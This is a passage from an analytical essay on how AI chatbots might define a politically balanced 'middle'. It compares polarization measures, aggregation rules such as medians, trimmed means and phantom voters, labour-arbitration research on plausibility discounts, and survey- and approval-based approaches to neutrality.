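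Removing the fringe questions cut GPT-5.5's left-only answers by more than half, and every left-only answer Claude was still giving was to a fringe question. For GPT-5.5, the percentages are consistent with a drop from 51 of 150 answers to 15 of 95. If those totals are right, about two-thirds of its answers to the removed questions were left-only. Only the list of positions that deserved a hearing had changed, not the models.

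The filter didn't remove every sign of a political lean, so an answer can evidently present the opposing view while favouring one side. On the remaining questions, stricter scoring still rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 15.8% of Claude's.

The 30% rule is a reasonable way to keep out positions that almost nobody holds, and it applies to both parties. A question about a $90 minimum wage would fail if too few Democrats supported it, and one about abolishing the minimum wage would fail if too few Republicans did. But the rule measures popularity rather than merit, so a position can come in when enough of a party's voters change their minds, which is why the replication's author calls balance a moving target. The threshold is also a choice, and at 10% more fringe questions would have stayed in.

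Tests give their authors influence because companies react to them. After NPR told Microsoft which questions had produced bad answers, Bing stopped showing AI summaries for those questions, and Google said it had updated some of its answers. A developer that wanted a better score on the *Post*'s original questions could train its model to argue for conquest. A campaign could easily write a test full of its own demands, but it would still have to persuade a developer, a newspaper or a government to take the test seriously.

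### What an extreme position costs

Taking an extreme position can backfire even when publicity is easy to get, because editors can ignore a demand they consider absurd and voters can abandon a party that makes it. Few serious actors will exaggerate just to shift a chatbot's answers if doing so loses them a lot of coverage or support.

Balcells, Martínez and vanderWilden (2025), in *Discounting extreme positions*, argue that when other voters regard a far-right party as a normal part of politics, moderates tend to doubt that it means its most extreme statements, so they penalize it less for them. A survey experiment in Spain partly supported this, finding the effect for the far right's extreme anti-LGBTQ+ statements but not for its embrace of the country's authoritarian past.

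So when a party is seen as normal, some of its extreme positions become easier to take, but not all of them. The experiment tested only the far right in Spain, but the same argument should apply to a radical left party that has become a familiar coalition partner.

Anonymous networks escape this penalty because they have no voters to lose. The Pravda network continues to publish despite a NewsGuard trust score of 7.5 out of 100. Developers and search companies can penalize it by filtering out its pages, but this harms the websites rather than a politician's career.

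An ordinary political party can shift a model's midpoint more easily, because its website isn't blacklisted and a chatbot asked about the parties' policies will look it up. Moderate voters may forgive the party for demanding a $30 minimum wage, or for promising to abolish the minimum wage, because they assume it will settle for something less extreme. A model that calculates a midpoint from published programmes would use the stated position without adjusting for the chance that the party doesn't mean it.

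## What happens when only one side radicalizes

If two sides move away from each other by the same amount, the midpoint between them doesn't change. In the earlier example, the sides propose minimum wages of $8 and $16. If the low side drops to $4 and the high side rises to $20, the gap doubles but the midpoint stays at $12. If only the high side moves, to $24, the gap also doubles, but the midpoint rises to $16.

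When the high pole moves out by u and the low pole by v, the gap grows by u + v and the midpoint shifts by

(u − v) / 2

Polarization usually means the sum of the two sides' outward movements, while a midpoint default shifts only with the difference between them. A statistic showing that two parties have moved apart therefore doesn't show whether the midpoint has moved. The midpoint can also move when the gap stays the same. If the sides go from $8 and $16 to $12 and $20, v is −$4 because the low pole has moved inward, and the midpoint rises by $4.

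The formula is the same whether a side exaggerates or has sincerely radicalized. Finding out whether one side has moved more than the other requires measuring u and v separately, and for American politics different measures give conflicting results.

### Votes in Congress

The most common evidence comes from roll-call votes, the recorded votes of individual members of Congress. The standard method, DW-NOMINATE, scores members from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), giving similar scores to those who often vote together. To make scores comparable across decades, it assumes that each member's score either stays the same or changes at a constant rate over their career.

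By this measure, Republicans moved much further than Democrats. According to Pew Research Center's *The polarization in today's Congress has roots that go back decades* (2022), the average House Democrat went from about −0.31 in 1971–72 to −0.38 fifty years later, and the average House Republican went from 0.25 to nearly 0.51. So u is about 0.26 and v about 0.07, and the midpoint between the two averages moved right by roughly 0.1. For the Senate, CNN (2022) gives changes of 0.28 for Republicans and 0.06 for Democrats, which moved the midpoint right by 0.11.

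The Democrats' small shift left came from the South, where their House members went from −0.144 to −0.383 while the rest stayed at about −0.38. The gap between the parties has kept growing since, mostly because Republicans have moved further right. Capital News Service's *Congress disagreeing on funding isn't new* (2025) calculates that House Republicans moved as far right in 14 years as House Democrats moved left in 45.

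Republican senator Richard Lugar's career shows how one party's radicalization changes who looks moderate. If he had kept his first-term ideology score of 0.341, he would have been the 12th most moderate Republican in the Congress of 2011–12, according to Good Authority's *Polarization is real and asymmetric*. Almost every new group of Republican senators had been more conservative than he was.

Critics object that the method doesn't account for what the votes are about. The Bulwark's *The Mismeasure of Ideology* compares a bill to repeal the income tax with a bill to cut it by one percent. If every Republican votes for each bill and every Democrat votes against it, the two bills affect the scores equally, even though repeal is far more extreme.

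Bateman, Clinton and Lapinski (2016), in *A House Divided?*, show how badly this can go wrong over a long period. They used the scores to predict how later politicians would have voted in 1877 on barring the army from keeping the peace at polling places, where soldiers had protected Black voters. According to the scores, John Lewis, a civil rights leader, would have been less likely to want that protection than Jack Flynt, who had signed a manifesto against school desegregation. When they accounted for what the votes were about, they found that today's parties disagree about civil rights within a narrower and more liberal range than in the decades after 1877, so the midpoint in actual policy on that issue has moved left.

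The objection is weaker over shorter periods. Moskowitz, Rogowski and Snyder (2022), in *Parsing Party Polarization in Congress*, avoided it by using a questionnaire that asked congressional candidates about the same core issues from 1996 to 2008. Members who answered more than once gave consistent answers, yet the parties still grew apart because more extreme newcomers replaced relatively moderate members. Nearly all of this divergence came from Republicans, and most of it concerned social issues. The sample covered only about 28% of the members who served in those years, though their roll-call scores polarized about as much as those of the whole House.

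The same result shows how a pole can move without manipulation. None of these members had to exaggerate or change their minds. Voters elected different people, and a model that defined the middle by the two parties in the House would have shifted in the same direction.

Measures that don't rely on roll-call votes give different results. In Good Authority's *Are Republicans really driving congressional polarization?*, the political scientist L.J. Zigerell looks at scores that Adam Bonica calculated from campaign donations. These scores compare members from different decades through shared donors, such as an interest group that gave money to one member in 1984 and another in 1996. By these scores, congressional Democrats have moved left slightly more than Republicans have moved right since 1980. Michael Bailey's scores, which compare politicians' positions on the same questions, such as a Supreme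 Court ruling, don't show Republicans moving further either. Zigerell doesn't think any of the three methods is best for every purpose.

Roll-call scores can also misplace the most extreme members. A left-wing Democrat may vote against a Democratic bill because it doesn't go far enough, and the method scores her as closer to the Republicans who opposed it for the opposite reason. The University of Chicago's *Roll-call votes may understate polarization in Congress, study finds* reports that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez and her allies, known as the Squad, ranked between the 56th and the 187th most liberal members of the House. After Fowler and Lewis corrected for such protest votes, the Squad made up six of the seven most liberal members. Anyone using the uncorrected scores to locate the political poles would therefore put the left pole in the wrong place.

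Recorded votes are also a small and selective part of what Congress does. *Tarnishing Opponents, Polarizing Congress* cites an estimate that only 11.9% of the bills that became law received a recorded vote in the House. If party leaders force recorded votes mainly on divisive bills, the parties will look further apart than they are across all of Congress's work.

### Expert ratings and party programmes

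The V-Dem Institute, a research centre at the University of Gothenburg, asked 665 experts to assess parties in 169 countries between 1970 and 2019. CNN (2020) reports that the experts' ratings showed the Republican Party becoming much more illiberal and moving closer to the ruling parties of Hungary and Turkey. The Democrats showed no similar shift, though they had become more populist since 2000.

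V-Dem finds one-sided movement elsewhere too. Arioli (2025), in *Rising Anti-Pluralism in Hungary's Fidesz Party*, describes how Hungary's governing party became less committed to democratic norms between 1990 and 2018. Podemos, on the Spanish left, and South Africa's ANC moved the other way and became less illiberal.

But the index combines a party's commitment to the democratic process, its treatment of opponents, its respect for minority rights and its attitude to political violence. It doesn't measure left and right, so a party could get a much worse score without changing its tax policy. The midpoint on taxes would then stay the same, while the midpoint on whether a losing candidate should accept an election result could move a long way.

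Critics may also distrust the experts, who could share a political lean. *New research finds a persistent and growing leftward tilt* (Dolan, 2026) describes a study that found published social science had leaned increasingly left for more than six decades. A growing lean among the experts might create a false trend in their ratings, whereas a constant lean would only make every right-wing party look worse. But the study examined publications, so it doesn't show that V-Dem's ratings are biased.

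The Manifesto Project classifies what parties write in their election programmes. According to Atlantic Sentinel's *Republicans now have more in common with the European far right* (2019), its data put the Republicans further right than France's National Rally and Britain's UKIP, and the Democrats closer to the centre than most centre-left parties in Europe. This comparison doesn't show how far either party had moved. A *New York Times* analysis quoted by the blog Fabius Maximus (2019) does describe movement on the left, with the Democratic programmes of 2012 and 2016 putting more emphasis on labour groups, equality and market regulation. However, emphasis is an imperfect measure of position, since a party can write more about wages without asking for higher ones.

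A model with users around the world also has to choose which countries' parties to include in its reference set. Adding European parties would move its midpoint on many American questions to the left, even though no party had changed its position.

### What voters think

Surveys of the public show nearly the opposite pattern from roll-call votes. In *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering*, Young, Ackland and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 35,000 responses to the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey, from 1988 to 2024. They used answers to 14 questions to sort people into two groups, making the members within each group as alike as possible, then tracked each group's average position.

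They didn't use party labels because people change labels. If a conservative Democrat starts calling herself a Republican, the two parties' average opinions can move apart even though hers haven't changed. Political scientists call this *sorting*. Sorting increased a great deal over the period, but the two groups' opinions also moved apart. On a scale from 0 to 1, the distance between them grew from 0.22 to 0.36, nearly all of it between 2008 and 2020.

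Most of that movement was on the left. On a scale from 0 (left) to 1 (right), the left-leaning group moved left by 0.0046 a year and the right-leaning group moved right by 0.0004. Over 36 years that comes to about 0.17 and 0.01, so the midpoint between the groups moved left by about 0.08. The University of Cambridge's *Political division in the US surged from 2008 onwards* reports these shifts as percentages, with the left 31.5% more socially liberal than in 1988 and the right 2.8% more conservative.

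These averages hide differences between issues. On half of the questions the two groups moved in opposite directions, and on the other half they moved the same way at different speeds, usually to the left. The averages also depend on which questions were asked. Five of the 14 concern inequality between Black and white Americans, and none concerns immigration, guns, trade or climate change. A survey with more questions on trade might have found more movement on the right.

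Some other surveys also find that Democrats moved more. The Bulwark describes figures showing that, over twenty years, Democratic voters moved further left on immigration, abortion and guns than Republican voters moved right, while voters in both parties moved left on same-sex marriage. But the choice of dates affects the result. In Pew data discussed in The Week's *The myth of asymmetric polarization*, the median Republican moved left between 1994 and 2004, then clearly back to the right by 2011.

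When Pew published voter data in 2014, its president said they undermined the idea of asymmetric polarization. Thomas Mann, who had popularized the idea with Norm Ornstein, objected in Brookings' *Asymmetrical polarization undermined?* that this summary lost important qualifications, such as the sharper Republican movement to the right in the previous decade. Mann's best-known evidence is also about members of Congress, and voters can move differently from the people they elect. The main measures imply these shifts in an American midpoint:

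| Measure | Who moved further | Where the midpoint went |
|---|---|---|
| House roll-call votes, 1971–2022 | Republicans | Right |
| Candidate questionnaires, 1996–2008 | Republicans | Right |
| Donations to members of Congress, since 1980 | Democrats, slightly | Slightly left |
| Opinion surveys, 1988–2024 | The left-leaning public | Left |

### Balance as a moving target

The independent replication of the *Washington Post* test offers a more recent example of one-sided movement. It argues that what counts as balanced keeps changing because Republicans under Trump have adopted positions that were far outside the American mainstream when ChatGPT first appeared. A model that supports birthright citizenship (the rule that almost everyone born in the United States is a citizen) now seems to side with the Democrats, although according to the replication, most conservatives agreed with the rule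 until very recently. The replication also argues that a model that cites the evidence that tariffs do harm hasn't become left-wing, because most Republicans used to cite the same evidence.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both parties once wanted an average tariff of 3% and one now wants 21%. A model that still recommends 3% will look partisan on any test that defines the two sides by the parties' current positions. A model that defaults to the midpoint will recommend 12% and look balanced, even if the research on tariffs hasn't changed. A developer who retrains the first model to improve its scores could turn it into the second.

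The replication cites no polling to support its claims about earlier Republican opinion. Birthright citizenship is also not purely a matter of opinion, because courts have to decide what the Constitution requires. The replication's examples all come from the right.

The 1988–2024 survey data contain a similar case on the left. One question was whether the country would have many fewer problems if people put more emphasis on traditional family ties. The two groups gave practically the same answer in 1988 but now disagree substantially, which the University of Cambridge attributes to a rise in progressive attitudes. A model that always answered from between the two groups would have drifted left over that period, but if it had kept the view they shared in 1988, it would look conservative today.

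### Whether following opinion is a fault

Someone could reply that a midpoint default is working as intended in such cases. If people really have changed their minds about families or tariffs, a model that kept giving the old answer would be imposing past opinions, while one that moves with the public is responding to them rather than being manipulated. This reply is strongest on questions of value.

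A default set between two political poles follows public opinion only if the poles reflect the public. Lee de-Wit, the Cambridge study's senior author, contrasts the US public's leftward movement on many issues with the rightward turn of Republican leaders. A default that took its poles from the two parties in Congress would therefore have drifted right while the public drifted left. The comparison is rough, because the roll-call scores for Congress mainly capture economic and governmental questions, while the survey of the public covers many social ones.

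Elected politicians' positions can shift quickly while voters' views stay the same. *Leapfrog Representation and Extremism* (2010) found that the House elected in 2004, with a Republican majority, was too conservative for the median American voter, and that the next one, with a Democratic majority, was too liberal. A model that defined the middle by whoever was in power would have moved from the right of the typical voter to the left.

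Leaders can also persuade the public. David Young, the Cambridge study's lead author, thinks voters learn from political elites which opinions go together. If union leaders demand $30 and their members come to agree a year later, the members' new opinion is real even if they got it from their leaders. A model that reports public opinion should then report the change. But if the model had moved towards $30 when the leaders first spoke, it would have reported a change in public opinion before anyone knew whether one would happen.

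The size of each side also matters. Suppose a country's voters fall into two camps of equal size, whose members want $10 and $20 on average. If the second camp comes to want $30, the midpoint between the camps and the average of all voters both rise from $15 to $20, so the midpoint is perfectly responsive to the change in voters' views. If the second camp contains only a fifth of the voters, the average rises by $2, from $12 to $14, while the midpoint still rises by $5.

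The United States is close to the first case. Young and colleagues found two groups of roughly equal size there, which is unusual. A model that used the two American camps' average opinions might therefore follow the public quite well, but it would overreact to small camps in many other countries. A model that takes its poles from the news is more likely to pick up the camps' loudest demands than their average opinions.

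Even a real change in public opinion shouldn't alter every answer. The question about family ties includes a causal claim, that stronger traditional families would reduce the country's problems. Whether they would doesn't depend on how many people believe it. A model should revise its estimate if new research on families appears, but a shift in public belief is poor evidence either way. A change in opinion may deserve some weight on the separate question of whether to value traditional families for their own sake.

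A party that now wants higher tariffs may have a new argument, for example that depending on foreign factories has become dangerous in wartime. A model should weigh that argument even if only one party makes it. But if the party has only repeated its demand more often, the repetition is evidence about the party, not about the merits of tariffs.

In practice, people usually promote a new demand with both argument and repetition. The wage test described earlier, which presents a demand with and without a new study, could also separate their effects for tariffs.

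### Who decides that a side has radicalized

A developer that wanted to stop its model from following a radicalized party would first have to decide which party had radicalized, a political judgement that many of its users would reject. Shellenberger (2026), in *The Data Is Now Overwhelming That It Was The Left*, claims that liberals became more than ten times more extreme than conservatives. Readers of V-Dem's ratings could just as confidently blame the Republicans.

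Neither claim settles the matter. The Cambridge figures, 31.5% and 2.8%, have a ratio of about eleven, but that ratio isn't very informative because the smaller number is close to zero. If the right had moved by 0.1% and the left by the same 31.5%, the ratio would be 315. A group that starts near the centre can also move some way left on a survey scale without becoming extreme. V-Dem's ratings concern democratic norms, so they can't show which side has moved further on wages or immigration.

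The choice of starting date is just as political. Capital News Service notes that Democrats moved more than Republicans after the Second World War, and that by the early 1960s the two parties were about equally far from the centre. Pew's comparison begins in 1971, after that movement. If a developer based its model's political middle on the views of 1988, it would preserve an old consensus on the family, which would please many conservatives. Choosing 2015 would preserve the Republican Party's earlier views on trade, which would please many of the party's opponents.

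Moving away from an earlier consensus also doesn't make a side wrong. In 1922 Congress was still arguing over whether to pass a law against lynching, and in 2006 the Senate voted 98 to 0 to renew the Voting Rights Act. A model built to discount whichever side had moved furthest would have discounted the people who demanded equal rights when few others did.

But a developer that keeps a midpoint default is also making a political choice, because the model's answers will shift towards whichever party moves furthest. An American developer that publicly corrected for a Republican shift would risk conflict with the executive order on "neutral, nonpartisan tools", while correcting for a Democratic shift would anger different users.

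On some factual questions, the developer can defend its model without calling anyone radical. If a user asks why the model's view of how tariffs affect prices hasn't changed along with the Republican Party's, the developer can point to the research. But research can't settle how much a country should value traditional families, so the developer would have to explain whose opinions its model takes as the starting point, and from which year.

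## Rules for finding a middle that are harder to move

A developer who wants a model to answer from the middle can use rules other than taking the midpoint between the poles. These rules ignore the outermost positions, discount the unreasonable ones, or base the middle on the public's views instead of campaigners'. All of them can face exaggeration, flooding and one-sided radicalization, and a rule that resists one of these well can be unusually vulnerable to another.

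### Medians and trimmed means

The *median* is the middle entry when the positions stand in order, or halfway between the middle two if their number is even. A *trimmed mean* drops a fixed number of entries from each end and averages the rest. The table applies both to the five wage proposals used earlier, with the trimmed mean dropping one entry from each end:

| Proposals | Midpoint of the poles | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
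|---|---|---|---|---|
| $8, $10, $12, $14, $16 | $12 | $12 | $12 | $12 |
| The highest rises to $24 | $16 | $13.60 | $12 | $12 |
| The two highest both rise to $24 | $16 | $15.60 | $15.33 | $12 |
| The highest rises to $24 and three new groups also demand $24 | $16 | $17.50 | $18 | $19 |

A single exaggerated demand changes the midpoint and the mean but leaves the trimmed mean and the median at $12. The same is true if the lowest proposal falls from $8 to $0.

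The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median gives people no reason to misstate their position if their preferences are *single-peaked*, meaning that each person has one favourite outcome and likes others less the further they lie from it in either direction. For example, the group that wants $14 finds the median of $12 too low. If it claims to want $24, the median stays at $12 because the group was already above it. If it claims to want less than $12, the median falls, which is worse for the group. It can't do better than tell the truth, whatever the other groups say. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the group that wants $10, and the group that wants $12 already gets what it wants.

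Moulin also worked out which other rules remove the incentive to lie. Suppose a rule uses only each person's favourite point, treats everyone alike, and never picks an outcome if another would suit someone better and no one worse. It removes the incentive only if it takes the median of the *n* stated positions and *n* − 1 extra positions fixed in advance. Economists call the extra positions phantom voters.

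The phantoms matter because many political disputes have only two prominent sides. The median of two numbers is their midpoint, so on its own it gives no protection against an extreme demand, and a trimmed mean would have nothing left to average. With one phantom at $12, demands of $8 and $16 give a median of $12, and so do demands of $8 and $24. A phantom at $15 would have made the median $15 in both cases. Whenever the phantom lies between the two sides, it becomes the median, so whoever sets the phantom chooses the result. Using the current minimum wage as the phantom would favour the status quo.

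Preferences aren't always single-peaked. A voter might want her country to send either a large force to a war or none at all, and consider a small force the worst choice. She could then have a reason to misstate her view even if the median position is chosen. It's usually reasonable to assume that preferences about a wage are single-peaked.

A trimmed mean is easier to exploit than a median. If the group that wants $14 asks for $24 while the other four proposals stay the same, its demand becomes the highest and the rule drops it. The $16 proposal is then one of the three that are averaged, and the answer rises from $12 to about $12.67. Any demand of $16 or more would have the same effect, so trimming limits what one exaggerator can achieve. Two exaggerators can exceed that limit because the rule drops only one of them, as the third row of the table shows.

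The median does badly against flooding. Three new demands for $24, added to the one already there, lift it to $19, which is higher than the result of any other rule in the table. The midpoint is easy to move by exaggerating, but here it stays at $16 because repeating an extreme demand doesn't make it more extreme. In the other direction, four demands for $0 alongside $10, $12, $14 and $16 would pull the median down to $5.

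Extremists can't move a median all the way to their position until they supply more than half of the entries, but a trimmed mean stops protecting against them once they outnumber the entries it drops. Supplying more than half of the entries is hard in an election, but in a chatbot's search results it might take five web pages.

A developer could count each organization once, however many pages it publishes. This would keep copied articles, like the Pravda network's, from shifting the median. But a union federation could still shift it if its member unions each announced their own demand for $24, as could an employers' federation whose trade associations each demanded $0. These are real organizations with real members, and the median doesn't show whether they reached their positions independently. A fixed list of recognized groups would prevent this tactic but would also exclude genuine new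 groups.

When one side sincerely radicalizes, the median doesn't change unless the middle entry does. If the groups at $14 and $16 come to want $20 and $24, the midpoint rises to $16 but the median remains $12. People worried about political drift will like that, but members of those two groups may object, as defenders of averaging do, that the median doesn't reflect how far they have moved.

In an evenly divided country, a small shift in opinion can also move the median a lot. If 51% of voters want $10 and 49% want $20, the median is $10. If 2% of voters then switch from $10 to $20, the median doubles, while the average rises by only 20 cents. Someone trying to move the median therefore does better to win over a few people near the middle than to make a more extreme demand. Politics arguably ought to work that way, but fake supporters move the median as much as real ones do.

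### How labour arbitrators treat extreme offers

Labour arbitrators have dealt with inflated demands for decades. When a union and a public employer can't agree on a contract, some American states have an arbitrator set the terms, often for workers such as police officers who aren't allowed to strike. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator can award any wage. Critics feared that arbitrators would split the difference between the two offers, which would lead each side to hold an extreme position instead of making concessions.

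Arbitrators have reasons to compromise. *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984) describes how New Jersey selected arbitrators for police and fire disputes. Each side received seven names, struck out three and ranked the other four. An arbitrator who wanted more work had to avoid angering either side. A company that sells a chatbot to both Democrats and Republicans is in roughly the same commercial position. *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes* (Bloom, 1988) adds that splitting the difference takes less effort than studying the case.

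Some states tried *final-offer arbitration* as a remedy, in which the arbitrator must choose one side's offer unchanged. By 1981, ten states had laws providing for each type of arbitration, according to *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining* (Bazerman and Farber, 1987).

Suppose an arbitrator thinks $12 is right and chooses whichever offer is closer to it. If the employer offers $8, a union that asks for $15 wins, but one that asks for $17 loses and gets $8. The union can't be sure what the arbitrator thinks, so each extra dollar it asks for makes winning more valuable but less likely. The employer faces the same trade-off when offering less.

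The deterrent works best if the parties judge their chances accurately, but they tend to overestimate them. In an experiment that Bazerman and Farber cite, negotiators on average gave their own final offer a 68% chance of winning, although only half of all final offers can win. Even so, unions and employers settle without an award much more often under final-offer arbitration than under conventional arbitration.

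This remedy would require a chatbot to endorse one side's proposal outright. A user who asks for a sensible minimum wage and gets the unions' exact figure will reasonably conclude that the chatbot has taken the unions' side. Most developers want to avoid that impression, even when the unions are closer to the truth.

### The plausibility discount

Conventional arbitrators may not split the difference as mechanically as the critics feared. They may instead apply a *plausibility discount*, giving a position less weight the further it lies from what the facts support. Bazerman and Farber (1983), in *Arbitrator Decision Making*, put the idea into a formula:

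award = g × (fact-based award) + (1 − g) × (compromise between the offers)

The fact-based award is what the arbitrator would choose without considering the offers, and g is a weight between 0 and 1. If g is 0, the arbitrator only compromises between the offers, and if g is 1, the offers have no influence. Bazerman and Farber's central assumption is that g rises as the offers move apart, so the arbitrator more or less ratifies the parties' agreement when they almost agree, but relies on the facts when they are far apart.

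To test this, they mailed 25 invented wage disputes to American arbitrators, 59 of whom sent back usable answers to all of them. These arbitrators had heard an average of 128 disputes over contract terms. Every case described the inflation rate, pay rises in similar contracts, local and national wages, the employer's finances and both final offers. The researchers varied the offers independently of the facts. In real disputes, the offers reflect facts that researchers can't see, so it is hard to tell whether the offers or the facts influenced the arbitrator.

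In one case, a radio company offered a 1.4% rise and the union wanted 13.2%, while similar contracts were rising by about 8%. Splitting the difference would have given 7.3%. The arbitrators awarded 7.94% on average, close to the rise in similar contracts, although individual awards varied a good deal.

Across all the cases, the weight on the facts rose steeply with the gap between the offers:

| Gap between the offers, in percentage points of pay | Estimated weight on the facts (g) |
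|---|---|
| 1.3 | 0.238 |
| 4.0 | 0.485 |
| 6.8 (the average gap) | 0.651 |
| 9.5 | 0.764 |
| 12.2 | 0.841 |

The published version of *Arbitrator Decision Making* (1985), which used answers from 64 arbitrators, found that the facts outweighed the offers in every case. Bazerman and Farber's 1987 paper summarizes later estimates that arbitrators gave the facts about 74% of the weight when the offers were close and 93% when they were far apart. All the estimates show the facts getting more weight as the gap between the offers grows, but they differ on how much arbitrators defer to two offers that nearly agree.

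When Bazerman and Farber assumed that g was the same in every case, the arbitrators seemed to give the employer's offer three times as much weight as the union's. When they let g vary with the gap, the two offers had about equal weight, although this estimate was imprecise. The apparent bias towards employers may therefore have come from arbitrators giving less weight to distant offers. Similarly, a chatbot that gives less weight to implausible demands will look politically biased against whichever side makes more of them.

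### How much exaggeration still pays

An invented version of the formula shows the effects and limits of a discount. In this version, the fact-based wage is $12, the employers offer $8, and the compromise is the midpoint between the two sides' offers. The discount uses g = D²/(D² + 64), where D is the gap between the offers in dollars.

| Union's demand | Weight on the facts (g) | Midpoint of the offers | Award |
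|---|---|---|---|
| $12 | 0.20 | $10 | $10.40 |
| $16 | 0.50 | $12 | $12.00 |
| $24 | 0.80 | $16 | $12.80 |
| $40 | 0.94 | $24 | $12.71 |

Raising its demand from $16 to $24 gains the union 80 cents, compared with $4 under a pure midpoint. Raising it further to $40 loses some of that gain, because the arbitrator then gives so little weight to the offers. The best demand is about $27, which yields roughly $12.83. The discount also restrains the employers. If the union asks for $16 and they cut their offer from $8 to $0, the award falls only from $12 to $11.20.

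In the first row, a union that asks for exactly what the facts support gets $1.60 less than that, because the employers' low offer still pulls the result down. It would get more by asking for $16. This sort of discount stops runaway demands, but it still rewards a union that asks for a few dollars too much or an employer that offers a few dollars too little.

Bazerman and Farber's numbers show the same pattern. If the facts support a 6% rise and the employer offers 5%, a union gets about 6.7% by asking for 10%, 6.9% by asking for 15% and 6.7% by asking for 20%. If the employer retaliates by cutting its offer to 2% when the union asks for 15%, the formula gives about 6.4%. The paper prints 5.1% for this case, apparently because the calculation leaves out the offers' share of the award.

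### Whether the offers or the award come first

Bloom doubts that the 25 invented cases resemble real arbitration. About 25% of the awards matched one side's offer exactly, and another 13% fell outside the range between the offers. Both outcomes are rare in practice. Because the researchers had set the offers without regard to the facts, some were so odd that Bloom suspects arbitrators took them for typing errors. He also points out that copying an offer that contains no information is itself a sign of being influenced by offers.

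He ran his own version with four cases based on real police pay disputes in New Jersey. According to Bazerman and Farber, he found that splitting the difference described the awards quite well. They reply that offers in realistic cases already reflect the facts, so the facts can affect an award through the offers.

Farber (1981) made a related argument in *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration*. If both parties expect an award of about $12, the employer may offer $10 and the union may ask for $14. An award of $12 then falls midway between the offers even if the arbitrator ignored both. Because the parties set their offers around the expected award, an observer who sees only the three numbers will wrongly think that the arbitrator split the difference.

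The same mistake is possible with chatbots. A model that recommends a figure halfway between two demands may have taken the midpoint, or it may have followed research that both sides had read before setting their demands. More answers of this kind won't show which explanation is right, but the wage test described earlier could.

Farber's argument is also a partial defence of the midpoint, since a compromise between two sensible offers is likely to be sensible. But the parties need a reason to keep their offers sensible. A union in arbitration has to worry about what the arbitrator will think of its demand. When it announces a demand to its members and the newspapers, it probably isn't considering how a chatbot will respond. Bazerman and Farber's reply to Bloom raises a similar problem. If arbitrators learn some of the facts from the offers, a party that misstates its offer distorts the arbitrator's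 information.

Farber proposed using closed offers to make the award independent of the parties' actual bargaining positions. A developer could apply the same principle by having a model choose a figure before it reads either side's demand, then report the demands separately. The demands couldn't influence a figure already chosen, although they may have appeared in the model's training text.

### What the discount costs

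A plausibility discount works well against repeated demands. Twenty copies of a demand for $24 don't change the gap between the offers, so the award stays the same. The fact-based figure is more vulnerable to repetition, because a model that takes its facts from the web can pick up claims that people have flooded it with.

The discount treats sincere radicals and exaggerators alike. A movement whose members really come to want $40 gets $12.71, and so does a union that only pretends to want $40. This is reasonable if the question is what wage would not harm employment, but harder to justify if the movement's values have changed.

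Any political lean in the fact-based figure also affects the answer. With offers of $8 and $24, a fact-based figure of $12 produced an award of $12.80. A model that wrongly put the figure at $15 would award $15.20, so $2.40 of its $3 error would end up in the award. It would also tend to regard the employers as the unreasonable side. A model that put the figure too low would tend to regard the unions that way.

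A model with a reliable figure might as well give that figure and ignore the offers. Arbitrators have reasons to consider the offers, such as the need for an award that both sides will accept and work under. A chatbot's answer isn't binding, so it has less need to compromise to gain acceptance.

### Taking the middle from the public

A developer could also find the middle by surveying the public instead of using campaigners' positions. Campaigners can't easily flood a survey of randomly chosen people with their supporters, because nobody can volunteer for it. A campaign that publishes a thousand articles won't change the results unless it persuades people. Online polls that anyone can join lack this protection.

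Exaggerated answers also have little effect on a survey's result. If one person in a survey of 1,000 says $90 instead of $15, the average rises by 7.5 cents and the median hardly moves. When only a party's leaders become more extreme, the survey result stays the same until voters follow them.

The survey should ask about the policy itself. A simpler method, copying the views of people who place themselves in the middle of a left–right scale, could leave the model further from the ordinary voter than its developer intended. Clarke, Eckerle and colleagues (2025) warn in *Extremism at the center* that this midpoint may lump moderates together with populists and other groups, and suggest that a distinct type of extremist may also choose it.

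Surveys record what people think before they have looked into a question. Phan and colleagues suggest citizens' assemblies as a target for training, because their members hear evidence and debate it before giving their views. Ireland held one before its 2018 referendum on abortion. Random selection keeps campaigners from filling an assembly with their supporters, and a member who takes an extreme position still has to convince the others.

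Anyone who wants to influence an assembly would do better to work on what its members hear and which options they are given. The organizers choose the expert witnesses and write the options, and lobbyists can approach members whose names are public. An assembly of 100 people is also small enough that chance alone could easily split it 58 to 42 on a question that divides the public evenly.

The larger obstacle is that nobody can convene an assembly, or even run a decent survey, on every local ballot measure and new tax proposal that people ask chatbots about. Without a survey, the model has to infer public opinion from the text it has processed, and a group could skew the result by publishing large amounts of text.

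### Answers that both sides approve of

Researchers can also ask people what they think of different answers. Stray's 2025 proposal, described earlier, was to pick the answer with the highest approval from its least satisfied side. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (Stray, Yang and colleagues, 2026) developed this into a standard called *maximum equal approval* and tested it on 7,434 people in the United States. Under this standard, an answer fails if another gets more approval from one side without getting less from the other. Among the answers that pass, the best is the one that the two sides approve of most equally.

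The researchers chose 20 disputes about values, including whether to raise the federal minimum wage to $15. For each dispute they collected ten questions, nearly all from Reddit, some neutral and others angry. Each question received eight answers. Five were the default answers of different models, and GPT-5.4 wrote the other three: one arguing for each side, and a balanced answer with a short paragraph of equal length for each. Participants stated their own position, read an answer without knowing which model had written it, and rated it. These are some of the average approval scores, on a scale from 0 to 1:

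| Answer | Conservative side | Liberal side |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided conservative | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| One-sided liberal | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4's default | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| Claude Opus 4.6's default | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Balanced | 0.68 | 0.69 |

The balanced answer came closest to maximum equal approval on 60% of the issues, and no other answer did so on more than 15%. On average, each side rated it only 0.06 below an answer that argued for its own view. The loss was larger on some issues, including abortion (26% for conservatives) and moving money from the police to social services (14% for liberals).

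The participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The researchers set quotas for conservatives, moderates and liberals, but the sample wasn't random and most participants were women, so the exact scores may not hold for the whole country. The general pattern probably does hold, because the gap between the balanced and the one-sided answers is large.

Like Stray's earlier proposal, this standard doesn't depend on how far apart the policies are. As long as researchers choose the raters, no one can skew the ratings by flooding the web with pages. But people on either side can still exaggerate how unhappy they are.

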